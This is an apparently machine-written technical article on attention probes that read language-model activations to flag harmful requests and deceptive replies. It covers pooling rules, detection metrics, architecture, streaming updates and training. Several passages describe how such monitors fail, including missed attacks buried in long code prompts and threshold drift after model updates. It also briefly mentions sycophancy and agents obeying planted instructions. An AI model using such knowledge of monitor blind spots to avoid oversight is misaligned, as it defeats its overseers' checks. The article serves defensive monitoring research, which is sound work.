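# Attention probes on language model activations: what they detect and how far their architecture matters

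## Activation probes and the need to turn many tokens into one score

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numbers as input, instead of the text the model receives or produces. Developers use such probes to watch for harmful requests, deceptive replies and other things that are hard or expensive to spot from the text alone. An attention probe is an activation probe that learns from examples how much weight to give each part of a text. It refines simpler probes, which combine the parts by a fixed rule such as an average.

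### Tokens, layers and the linear probe

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, two open models from Meta. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. An activation is its value for one token at one layer, so a text of 500 tokens produces 500 activations at each layer. Most probes use activations from a single layer, often near the middle of the stack.

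The simplest probe is linear. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear classifiers to the layers of neural networks without changing the networks themselves. They wanted a gauge of how well a flat boundary could separate the classes at each depth. For a yes-or-no question, such a probe consists of a learned vector $w$, as long as the activation $h$, and a learned constant $b$. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and adds the constant:

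$$s = w^\top h + b$$

The score $s$ can be any number, so the probe passes it through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Take a toy activation with two entries, $h = (2, 1)$, and a probe with $w = (1.5, -0.5)$ and $b = 0.5$. The score is $3 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 3$, and the sigmoid turns that into 0.95. A score of −1 would have become 0.27. The operator then picks a threshold, and the system flags whatever lands above it. (The output looks like a probability, but nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that 95% of the texts scoring 0.95 are really harmful.)

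The usual alternative is a guard model, a second language model that reads the conversation and classifies it. This adds to the cost of inference. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds about 25% when used as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), describing misuse detection at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write that a guard as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost.

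A probe avoids a second reading of the text because it uses activations the monitored model already computes to answer. A linear probe adds only about one vector product per token. A probe also adds less delay than a guard model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) explains that a guard model's running time is added to generation time, whereas a probe runs alongside generation, so the user waits only for the slower of the two. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) notes that these savings apply only if the text has already gone through the monitored model and the operator kept the activations. Text from elsewhere needs a full pass through the model before a probe can score it.

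### Many activations, one label

The probe described so far scores one activation, but the label it has to predict applies to a whole text. An expert who labels a 3,000-token conversation as a request for help with a cyberattack does not mark which tokens made it one, and often no single token did. A pooling rule is therefore needed to turn the 3,000 scores into one.

Reading only the final token avoids the need to combine many tokens, but it loses information. In models of this type, information flows from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last activation can draw on everything before it, and *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) treats it as a kind of summary for that reason. However, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that each activation holds the earlier context only in compressed and filtered form, and that pooling can recover signal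 that no single position retains.

A probe assigns scores $s_1, \dots, s_T$ to the $T$ tokens of a text. The table lists the common fixed rules for combining them into one score, with the result of each for a three-token text with scores −1, 3 and −1.

| Pooling rule | Score for the whole text | Result for −1, 3, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} s_t$ | 0.33 |
| Last token | $s_T$ | −1 |
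| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | 3 |
| Maximum of rolling means, window of $k$ tokens | $\max_{t \ge k} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=t-k+1}^{t} s_j$ | 1 (for $k = 2$) |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | $\max_t m_t$, where $m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\, m_{t-1}$ and $m_0 = 0$ | 1.25 (for $\alpha = 0.5$) |
| Softmax over the scores | $\sum_t a_t s_t$, where $a_t = e^{s_t} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$ | 2.86 |

Of the two rules in the middle of this range, the rolling mean averages the scores within a short window that slides along the text, and keeps the highest average. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), for instance, uses windows of 16 tokens. The EMA keeps a running average in which older tokens count for less and less. At $\alpha = 0.5$, each new token counts for half of the running value and everything before it for the other half. In the example, the running value goes from −0.5 to 1.25 and then to 0.125,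 and the rule keeps the peak of 1.25.

Softmax pooling is a weighted average in which each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score. If three tokens score −1, 3 and −1, the exponentials are about 0.37, 20.1 and 0.37, so the middle token gets 96% of the weight and the result is close to the maximum score. An attention probe also takes a weighted average, but it learns the weights separately from the scores.

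The same probe on the same three activations gives scores from −1 to 3, depending on which of the six rules combines the token scores. After the sigmoid, with a threshold of 0.5, every rule except the last-token rule flags the text. At a threshold of 0.9, only the maximum and the softmax flag it.

Methods with the same name can be implemented differently. For a linear probe, the average of the scores equals the score of the average activation, so Cunningham and colleagues can train their mean probe on one stored vector per text. This equivalence does not extend to the maximum. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* takes the largest value across tokens separately for each entry of the vector, and the resulting vector may not match any token in the text. For the EMA, Cunningham and colleagues apply the sigmoid to each token's score before smoothing, while Kramár and colleagues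 smooth the raw scores.

### Which texts suit which rule

A probe can use the mean over tokens when the evidence is spread through the text, or the last token when the evidence is at the end. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found both cases in a single model, Llama-3.1-8B. To recognise high-stakes conversations, such as those about medical or legal trouble, a probe needs information about the whole situation. On real conversations, their best mean-pooled probe reached an AUROC of 0.774, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and neither last-token probe exceeded 0.69.

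The order reversed for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. The replies in that dataset followed a template and usually differed only in the final word. The best last-token probe scored 0.879 on unfamiliar arithmetic questions, while the mean-pooled probes came last because they averaged the one informative word with a dozen shared ones. This reversal seems due as much to how the dataset was built as to sycophancy itself.

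A developer can also move the evidence to the end of the text. Cunningham and colleagues append a short question to the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and read the activation at the question's final token. This suffix probe performed about as well as their EMA probe and clearly better than the plain mean, though the model must process the extra tokens.

The maximum works well for texts in which a few words determine the label. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that the maximum and the rolling means nearly matched the better rules on one set of medical dialogues, and suggest that specific words determined the label there. However, the maximum is sensitive to outliers, since one odd token can push a harmless text over the threshold. Rolling means and the EMA are less sensitive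 because it takes a short run of high scores, or one very high score, to cross the threshold. This makes them a natural choice for detecting a harmful passage inside a longer text.

Text length affects some of these rules much more than others. Suppose the token that scores 3 sits deep inside a text of 1,000 tokens and the other 999 all score −1. The maximum is still 3 and the EMA still peaks at about 1, but the mean falls to −0.996. A 16-token rolling mean peaks at −0.75, so a single high token is not enough to make it positive. The softmax rule, which gave nearly the same score as the maximum on three tokens, drops to −0.79 because the other 999 tokens together outweigh the high token, even though it has 55 times the weight of any one of them.

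Kramár and colleagues measured the effect on attack requests buried in very long prompts of computer code. Their mean-pooled linear probe missed 99.1% of these attacks. The EMA version missed only 1.7%, but it flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the mean-pooled probe. A rule that keeps the peak score has more chances to raise a false alarm as the text grows. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent opportunities has a 40% chance of raising at least one. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the 40% figure does not apply directly, but false alarms still become more likely as the text grows. Kramár and colleagues also chose their thresholds on short prompts, where peak scores tend to be lower, so some of the EMA probe's false alarms may be due more to that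 choice than to the pooling rule.

A comparison of pooling rules can mislead in another way, if the probe learns under one rule and works under another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares last-token scoring with maximum pooling for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The maximum did worse in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC. But the probe's vector came from last-token activations throughout, and the paper itself draws only the narrow conclusion that such a vector does not transfer to scoring every token. A vector fitted for the maximum might have done better. (The EMA probes above have the same split, since their developers train them as mean probes and change the rule afterwards.)

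### Measuring detection

At any threshold, a probe can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the probe flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is one minus the false negative rate. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, so neither means much without the other.

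AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sums up all thresholds at once. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it equals the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

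Here $S^+$ is the score of the harmful text and $S^-$ is the score of the harmless text. Bajwa and Poesio give a decent reason to compare probes by AUROC rather than accuracy. Accuracy requires a threshold, and a threshold doesn't mean the same thing for two probes whose scores are on different scales.

But an operator has to run the probe at one threshold, usually a strict one. A common measure is the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, which is the share of harmful texts that score above a threshold that 1% of harmless texts exceed.

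A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect no harmful texts at a 1% false positive rate. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harmless texts and 100 harmful ones. Probe A gives its highest scores to 20 of the harmless texts, the next highest to all 100 harmful texts, and the lowest to the remaining 980 harmless texts. Every harmful text scores above 980 of the 1,000 harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.98. But a 1% false positive rate allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold must fall among the 20 top-scoring harmless texts, above every harmful one.

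Probe B scores 90 harmful texts above all the other texts and scores the remaining ten at random among the harmless ones. Its AUROC is lower, $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, but at the same 1% it catches at least 90 of the 100 harmful texts.

Real monitors show milder versions of this. One of Gao's monitors, which combined activations with features of the wording, reached an AUROC of 0.957 on high-stakes inputs, but caught only 64% of the positives at a threshold meant to keep false alarms under 5%. Gao set that threshold cautiously, from only 69 harmless examples, and the actual false positive rate was 0.7%. On AgentDojo, a test of whether AI agents obey malicious instructions planted in the data they read, a mean-pooled probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts but caught none of the 38 positive cases at its 5% threshold. That test is small, but nobody could have predicted this result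 from the AUROC alone.

AUROC also stays the same when all scores shift together. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe and its threshold fixed while the language model was updated. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons.

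False positive rates as low as 1% matter because harmful texts are rare. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a 1% false positive rate produces about 10,000 false alarms, so even if a probe catches every harmful conversation, roughly 99 out of 100 flags are wrong. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers calibrated their classifiers to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary chats. A higher false positive rate makes sense when a flag only sends the text to a second, more careful classifier.

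Some teams use measures that emphasize low false positive rates. Cunningham and colleagues use a log-space AUROC, which covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%. Kramár and colleagues report a weighted average of error rates. The weights are 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the rate of missed attacks, and 2 for the false positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. A ranking of probes by this average partly reflects those weights.

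All of these measures depend on the texts they are computed on. Distribution shift is a difference between a probe's training data and the data it is used on, such as longer prompts, another language, or real users in place of synthetic ones. Bajwa and Poesio's mean-pooled logistic probe for high stakes scored 0.993 on held-out examples of its own synthetic training data and 0.774 on the real conversations. All five of their probes for that task lost between 0.20 and 0.28, more than the difference between any two pooling rules on the same conversations. The loss was much smaller when the new texts had the same format as the training data, as with their arithmetic questions.

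## How an attention probe computes its score

An attention probe has two learned vectors, each as long as an activation. The query vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and the value vector $v$ determines the token's score before weighting. A linear probe has the equivalent of a value vector (the $w$ of the previous section) but no query vector, so it weights tokens by a fixed rule.

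### From activations to one number

Take a text of $T$ tokens with activations $h_1, \dots, h_T$. The probe computes its output in four steps:

1. It multiplies the query vector with each activation, as a linear probe does with $w$. The result, $r_t = q^\top h_t$, is the token's attention score.
2. It applies a softmax to the attention scores, which turns them into positive attention weights that add up to 1.
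3. It multiplies the value vector with each activation in the same way. The result, $s_t = v^\top h_t$, is the token's value.
4. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

As a formula:

$$f = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\, s_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{r_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{r_j}}$$

A learned constant and the sigmoid follow, as in a linear probe.

Suppose the three tokens from the previous section still have values −1, 3 and −1, and their attention scores are 0, 2 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 1, 7.39 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 9.39, gives weights of about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. The output is $-0.11 + 2.36 - 0.11$, or about 2.15. With the constant at zero, the sigmoid converts this to 0.896, just below a threshold of 0.9. If the attention scores were 2, 0 and 0 instead, most of the weight would fall on the first token, and the same values would give an output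 of −0.57.

Only the differences between attention scores affect the weights. Scores of 100, 102 and 100 give the same weights as 0, 2 and 0. Because the weights add up to 1, the output lies between the lowest and the highest token value.

The activations of Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 entries, so an attention probe on that model has 16,384 weights, while a mean-pooled linear probe has 8,192. McKenzie and colleagues, who worked with this model, estimate that the attention probe also needs twice as much arithmetic per token.

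Some papers describe the same computation in a different order. Bajwa and Poesio first take the weighted average of the activations and then apply a linear classifier to that average. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* splits the probe in the same way into a pooling function and a readout. The output is identical, as it is for a mean-pooled linear probe:

$$\sum_t a_t\,(v^\top h_t) = v^\top \Big(\sum_t a_t\, h_t\Big)$$

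Scoring tokens first gives a researcher a score to plot for each token, while the other form shows more clearly that the classifier is a single direction in activation space. Bajwa and Poesio used that direction, the value vector, for steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations to push the model's replies towards a behaviour. They did not use the query vector, which is the other half of the probe.

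The sum can leave out some of the text's tokens. In Bajwa and Poesio's training data for high-stakes conversations, 53% of the tokens were template tokens, which the chat format adds around each message. These tokens were the same for both classes and diluted the pooled signal, so Bajwa and Poesio excluded them. A mean-pooled probe needs this exclusion more than an attention probe, which can at least in principle learn to give such tokens little weight.

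### Adding heads

One query vector and one value vector make up a head. Shabalin and Belrose (2025), of the research group EleutherAI, extended the probe to several heads, each with its own pair of vectors and its own softmax. The probe adds up their outputs:

$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{k,t}\; v_k^\top h_t, \qquad a_{k,t} = \frac{e^{q_k^\top h_t}}{\sum_{j} e^{q_k^\top h_j}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads, and $q_k$ and $v_k$ belong to head $k$. The number of weights is proportional to $H$, so eight heads on Llama-3.3-70B would need 131,072 weights.

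The weights in a single head sum to 1, so when two passages both matter, putting more weight on one leaves less for the other tokens. A second head has its own weights, which also sum to 1. Suppose the probe above has a second head with attention scores 4, 0 and 0 and values −1, 0 and 0. This head puts 96% of its weight on the first token and contributes −0.96, which lowers the total from 2.15 to 1.18. Hypothetically, the first head might respond to the name of a weapon and the second to signs that the text is a novel, and the final score would be the sum of their contributions.

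### One query for the whole text

Attention probes are named after the attention layers inside a language model, which also use a softmax to turn products with a query into weights. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, describes the standard version of these layers. For each position, the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at one position with the key at that position and each earlier one, divides the results by the square root of the query and key vectors' dimension, and passes them through a softmax. It then uses the resulting weights to average the value vectors.

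In a language model's attention layer, each head computes a query from every token, so a text of 500 tokens has 500 queries and about 125,000 attention weights per head. An attention probe has one query per head, which is learned in training and then the same for every text, so it has 500 weights per head for that text. The probe's values are single numbers instead of vectors.

The probe has no keys either, and it loses nothing by this. Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, give the reason for probes on image models, and the algebra carries over. A probe with keys would multiply each activation by a learned matrix $W$ before comparing it with the query. But

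$$q^\top (W h_t) = (W^\top q)^\top h_t$$

and $W^\top q$ is just another vector as long as an activation. The probe can learn that vector directly. For activations with 8,192 entries, this saves a matrix that could hold 67 million weights.

The probe computes each token's attention score from that token's activation alone, and other tokens affect the token's weight only through the sum in the softmax. Any relation between words, such as a "not" that reverses a later phrase, must therefore already be present in the activations, where the language model's own attention layers can put it. Some probes use more than a weighted average. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* also describes a covariance probe, which measures how the entries of the activations vary together across a text.

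Some probes still divide the score by the square root of the number of entries in the query vector. *ReLope* (2026) does so in a probe that predicts whether a model will answer questions about text and images correctly. The division is meant to reduce the risk of saturation, where one token gets nearly all the weight and training barely changes the query vector any more. For 8,192 entries the divisor is about 90, so a probe without the division can produce the same weights with a query vector about 90 times smaller. The division therefore affects training more than what the finished probe can compute.

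### Fixed rules as special cases

Most of the fixed pooling rules from the previous section correspond to particular settings of the query vector. The table gives each rule's output for the values −1, 3 and −1.

| Setting of the attention probe | Equivalent pooling rule | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $q = 0$ | Mean | 0.33 |
| $q = v/5$ | Softmax with temperature 5 | 1.11 |
| $q = v$ | Softmax with temperature 1 | 2.86 |
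| $q = c\,v$, with $c$ growing without limit | Maximum | 3 |
| $q = 0$, with a steep position bias | Last token | −1 |

When the query vector is zero, every attention score is zero and every token gets the same weight, so the probe is mean-pooled. EleutherAI's probes start training from this point, and *ReLope* starts close to it. Both then learn to weight tokens unequally.

The softmax probe uses a single vector to compute both a token's weight and its value. McKenzie and colleagues divide its token scores by a temperature of 5 before the softmax, which spreads the weight more evenly. At any temperature, though, a token can get a large weight only if its value is high, so a token that is strong evidence against the label gets almost no weight. An attention probe doesn't have this restriction, so it can learn to give a large weight to a kind of token that indicates a text is harmless.

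The probe needs information about position to select the last token. EleutherAI multiplies the token's position by a learned slope $m$ and adds the result to the attention score, so that $r_t = q^\top h_t + m\,t$. This is a version of ALiBi, a method for giving attention layers information about position. If the query vector is zero, each token gets $e^m$ times the weight of the token before it. At $m = 0.69$, the weight halves with each step back from the end, the same decay as an exponential moving average with $\alpha = 0.5$. At $m = 5$, more than 99% of the weight is on the last token.

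Rolling means and the EMA are not in the table because their score is the highest of many local averages, which a single weighted average over the whole text cannot in general reproduce.

With the best possible setting of its vectors, an attention probe does at least as well as the pooling rules it contains. But training has to find that setting from limited data, so a trained probe can do worse. On Neurons-In-A-Haystack, a collection of datasets where last-token probes generally beat mean-pooled ones, EleutherAI's eight-head probes were not clearly better than last-token probes, and their results were noisy.

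### Where the design came from

Researchers used learned pooling on image models before applying it to language models. An image model splits a picture into patches and computes an activation for each. Many such models learn by reconstructing hidden patches or predicting the next one, which spreads the useful information over the whole picture. A linear probe that reads a single summary position can therefore make the model look worse than it is. *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024) introduced an "Attentive Probe" to address this. It has several heads with learned queries and keeps both the key matrix and the value matrix. With activations of length $d$, it has $2d^2 + d$ weights. For activations with 8,192 entries, that would be 134 million weights, over 8,000 times as many as in a single head of the kind described above. The version by Psomas and colleagues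 drops the key matrix but keeps the value matrix, because a classifier for hundreds of kinds of object needs more than one number per patch.

The earliest attention probe on language models that Shabalin and Belrose know of was a by-product of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025), which tested whether sparse autoencoders make better probes. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few of the many thousands of features it has learned. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, probes on these features beat the best ordinary probes on just 2.2% of datasets.

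Earlier work from Anthropic found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoder features over raw activations. It pooled both over tokens by taking the highest value of each feature or each activation entry. This is reasonable for features, because a high value anywhere in the text suggests that the feature occurs there. But single entries of a raw activation are unlikely to have a meaning of their own, so the comparison was probably unfair to raw activations.

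Kantamneni and colleagues reran it on 60 datasets. Pooled feature probes won 19.6% of the time against ordinary last-token probes. The team then gave the raw activations a pooling method that suited them, with one learned vector for the weights and another for the values, and let both sides choose between pooled and last-token versions. The features' win rate fell to 8.7%. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, who led the project, had first argued for sparse autoencoder probes in a post on the forum LessWrong. They later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative", and that the attention-based probe had removed most of the gain from pooling. (These win rates compare features with raw activations. They don't tell how much attention adds over a plain mean.)

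McKenzie and colleagues took up the single-head form and made it their main probe for high-stakes conversations. Shabalin and Belrose then added heads and the position bias. Kramár and colleagues put a small neural network in front. Their probe first passes each activation through an MLP, which all heads share:

$$y_t = \mathrm{MLP}(h_t)$$

The probe then applies the query and value vectors to $y_t$ instead of $h_t$, and the rest of the computation stays the same. Because the MLP contains ReLU steps, which set negative numbers to zero, the attention score and the value can depend on combinations of properties that no single direction in the residual stream captures. However, the value vector no longer corresponds to one direction in the model's activations, so it can't be used directly for the kind of steering that Bajwa and Poesio did. Kramár and colleagues also designed variants that replace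 the weighted average over the whole text, including the MultiMax probe and the rolling-window attention probe.

### Updating the score token by token

A monitor often has to score a reply while the model is still writing it. Kramár and colleagues show that the probe can do this without recomputing the weights of earlier tokens, even though each new token changes the sum in the softmax denominator and therefore all of those weights.

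Let $A_n$ be the output of one head after $n$ tokens, and $Z_n$ the sum of the exponentials so far:

$$A_n = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r_j} s_j}{Z_n}, \qquad Z_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r_j}$$

The numerator equals $Z_n A_n$. A new token adds $e^{r_{n+1}} s_{n+1}$ to the numerator and $e^{r_{n+1}}$ to the denominator, so

$$A_{n+1} = \frac{Z_n A_n + e^{r_{n+1}} s_{n+1}}{Z_{n+1}}, \qquad Z_{n+1} = Z_n + e^{r_{n+1}}$$

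Now write $\beta_{n+1} = e^{r_{n+1}} / Z_{n+1}$ for the weight of the new token. Then $Z_n / Z_{n+1} = 1 - \beta_{n+1}$, and the formula simplifies to

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}\,(s_{n+1} - A_n)$$

With each new token, the output moves a fraction of the way towards that token's value, and the fraction equals the token's weight. An exponential moving average works the same way, but with a constant fraction $\alpha$.

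In the three-token example, $A_1 = -1$ and $Z_1 = 1$. The second token raises $Z$ to 8.39 and has a weight of 0.88, so the output rises to $-1 + 0.88 \times 4 = 2.52$. The third token has a weight of 0.11 and lowers the output to 2.15, the same result as before. After two tokens the sigmoid gives 0.93, so a monitor that checks the running score against a threshold of 0.9 would raise an alarm there, while a monitor that scores only the whole text would not.

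The exponentials can get very large. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, $e^{89}$ already exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Kramár and colleagues therefore store the logarithm $\ell_n = \log Z_n$ in place of $Z_n$ and update it as

$$\ell_{n+1} = m + \log\big(e^{\ell_n - m} + e^{r_{n+1} - m}\big), \qquad m = \max(\ell_n, r_{n+1})$$

(This $m$ is unrelated to the slope of the position bias.) Neither exponent exceeds zero, so neither exponential overflows. The new token's weight is then $\beta_{n+1} = e^{\,r_{n+1} - \ell_{n+1}}$.

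Each head thus needs to store only $A_n$ and $\ell_n$, and the probe can discard each token's activation after processing it. Ten heads store 20 numbers regardless of the text's length, whereas storing the activations of 1,000 tokens would take about 8.2 million numbers if each activation has 8,192 entries. The work per token is constant, so the total grows linearly with the length of the text. A language model's attention layers cannot use this method, because each new token has a new query that must be compared with all the earlier keys.

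The derivation requires a constant query vector. It still works with a shared MLP, which handles each token separately, and with EleutherAI's position bias. The bias causes no problem even if the operator counts positions back from the end, because a new token then shifts all earlier attention scores by the same amount, and such shifts don't affect the softmax. As Kramár and colleagues point out, the derivation fails for a probe with several layers of attention pooling.

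### What attention weights explain about a decision

The output is the sum of one contribution per token, $a_t s_t$. In the example, the contributions are −0.11, 2.36 and −0.11. A plot of the attention weights alone doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the score, because it leaves out the values.

McKenzie and colleagues plotted the weights and values for two prompts, calling them "attention scores" and "concept scores". In one prompt, "money" and "launder" had the highest values and also high weights, and the probe classified the text as high-stakes. In the other, "jammer" had a high value, but the largest weights fell on "research" and "purposes", which had low values, and the probe classified the text as low-stakes. A reader who saw only the weights might have taken "research" and "purposes" for the suspicious words, and the values alone would not have explained the classification.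 A softmax probe could not have made this decision in the same way, because it cannot give its largest weight to a token with a low value.

Even the full contribution doesn't measure what would happen without the token. In the example, the first token contributes −0.11. If the probe leaves it out, the remaining weights grow to make up for the missing weight, and the output rises from 2.15 to 2.52, a change more than three times the size of the contribution. Deleting a word from the prompt also changes the activations the language model computes for everything after it. Finding out whether a word caused a decision therefore requires deleting it and running the model again. McKenzie and colleagues did this with a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors. The probe flagged the question as high-stakes, but stopped doing so when they removed "emergency".

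A large weight at "purposes" shows which position the probe reads, but the evidence could have come from a much earlier sentence, because activations carry information from earlier tokens.

The concentration of the weights is easier to measure. EleutherAI computed their entropy, $-\sum_t a_t \log a_t$, which is zero if one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\log T$, if all tokens share it equally. Longer texts allow higher entropy, so the entropy is compared with the maximum for a text of the same length. The weights 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11 have an entropy of 0.67 out of a possible 1.10, a ratio of 0.61. The average entropy over texts and heads varied a lot between datasets and generally rose with the number of heads.

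This may mean that several heads let a probe gather evidence more widely, but the average ratio can't distinguish heads that learned to attend broadly from heads that training hardly changed. Every head starts with a query vector of zero, where the ratio is exactly 1, so a head that has hardly changed would still have a ratio close to 1. Psomas and colleagues went further on image models by relating each head's attention map to its usefulness. Heads with sharper maps, focused on the object in the picture, added more to accuracy, and different heads in their design covered different parts of the object.

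*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compared the attention weights inside a language model with the causal importance of the same connections. The weights were a fair guide to which layers mattered but a poor guide to which heads did. A probe's attention weights should mislead less, because after computing the weighted sum, the probe only adds a constant and applies a sigmoid.

With this caution, the weights can still point to problems in a dataset. EleutherAI looked at the texts that produced the highest outputs for its single-head probes. On Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies, the probe put its weight on gender-related words. This is appropriate for a probe meant to detect gender, but if the probe were meant to detect profession, it would suggest that the probe had learned a stereotype. Researchers could check by swapping those words and seeing whether the score changes.

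## How attention probes are trained

To train an attention probe, developers collect and label texts, run the model on them and store the activations from a chosen layer. They then fit the probe's query and value vectors by minimising the cross-entropy error between its predictions and the labels, and choose a threshold using texts they kept out of training.

### Labelled texts and stored activations

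Kramár and colleagues took their attack requests from a set that cybersecurity experts had selected and labelled. The harmless examples came mostly from user traffic and Gemini's training data. Their training set had 3,175 texts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short requests and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. EleutherAI used public labelled datasets, such as news articles sorted by subject. Other teams use a language model to write or label the texts, as McKenzie and colleagues did for high-stakes conversations.

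Training an attention probe takes more storage than training a mean-pooled one. A mean-pooled probe needs only the average activation of each text, but an attention probe needs every token's activation because its attention weights change during training. At 500 tokens per text, 8,192 entries per activation and two bytes per entry, the activations for 3,175 texts take up 26 gigabytes, while the averages would take up 52 megabytes.

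Kramár and colleagues recommend writing the activations to disk once and reusing them for every probe design, so that the large model runs only once. This is practical because their probes read a single layer. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, whose probes read many layers, recomputes the activations during training instead.

### What each training step changes

For a text with label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and probe output $p$ after the sigmoid, the cross-entropy loss is

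$$L = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

A harmful text costs 0.11 if the probe gives it 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1, so confident mistakes count most. Training adds up the losses of many texts and moves each vector a small step in the direction that lowers the total. For one text and one head, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = (p-y)\sum_t a_t h_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial q} = (p-y)\sum_t a_t\,(s_t - f)\,h_t$$

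where $f$ is the head's output, the weighted average of the token values. The value vector learns from the weighted average activation, much as a linear probe does. The query vector learns from the differences between each token's value and the head's output. On a harmful text, each step shifts weight towards tokens with above-average values. On a harmless text, it shifts weight towards tokens with below-average values.

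In the earlier example of three tokens with values −1, 3 and −1, a query vector of zero gives each token a weight of one third. The output is 0.33, which the sigmoid turns into 0.58. If the text is harmful, the loss falls fastest when the second token's attention score rises twice as much as each of the other two falls. But training can change these scores only by changing the query vector, which also changes the scores in every other text.

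EleutherAI initialises the query vector to zero, so the probe starts by weighting all tokens equally, as a mean-pooled probe does, and the weights become unequal only through training. A random query vector would arbitrarily favour some tokens before training began. Even small random entries could produce large differences between attention scores, because each activation has thousands of entries.

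The value vectors start out random. If they also started at zero, every head would receive the same gradient at every step, and all eight heads would stay identical.

### Two published recipes

| | EleutherAI | Kramár and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, three layers of each | Gemini 2.5 Flash, the middle layer |
| Before pooling | Nothing | MLP with two layers of width 100 |
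| Starting point | Query zero, values random | Random, depending on the seed |
| Optimiser | AdamW, 500 steps | AdamW, 1,000 steps, learning rate 0.0001, all texts in every step |
| Weight decay | Best of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 over five folds | 0.003 |
| Held-out texts | 20% of the same dataset | Separate validation and test sets, partly from other sources |

The middle layer is a compromise between the early layers, which have combined little of the context, and the last ones, which are mainly involved in predicting the next token. EleutherAI used three layers per model, so its results depend less on one choice of depth.

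The MLP lets the probe respond to combinations of properties and reduces the number of entries in the activation. For activations with 8,192 entries, its two layers would have about 829,000 weights, while each query or value vector after it would have only 100, so most of the probe's learned weights are in the MLP.

AdamW is a standard optimiser that gives each weight its own step size, based on that weight's recent gradients. A weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at 0.0001 it can travel about 0.1 in 1,000 steps. A low learning rate makes training steadier but needs more steps, and settings that suit a large probe can leave a small one undertrained. (EleutherAI trained its mean-pooled and last-token probes with a different optimiser, LBFGS, and found that mean-pooled probes did better with it than with AdamW.)

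Kramár and colleagues compute each step from the whole training set, which is called full-batch training. Most neural networks learn from small random batches, which adds noise to every step. Full-batch training avoids that noise and was also easier to implement, since the software loads all activations once and keeps them in memory.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step to limit overfitting, where a probe memorises its training texts and does badly on new ones. The risk is considerable because an activation has thousands of entries. With 600 texts and 4,096 entries per activation, a linear probe can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. EleutherAI's software includes an example that deliberately overfits a two-head attention probe to random numbers with random labels.

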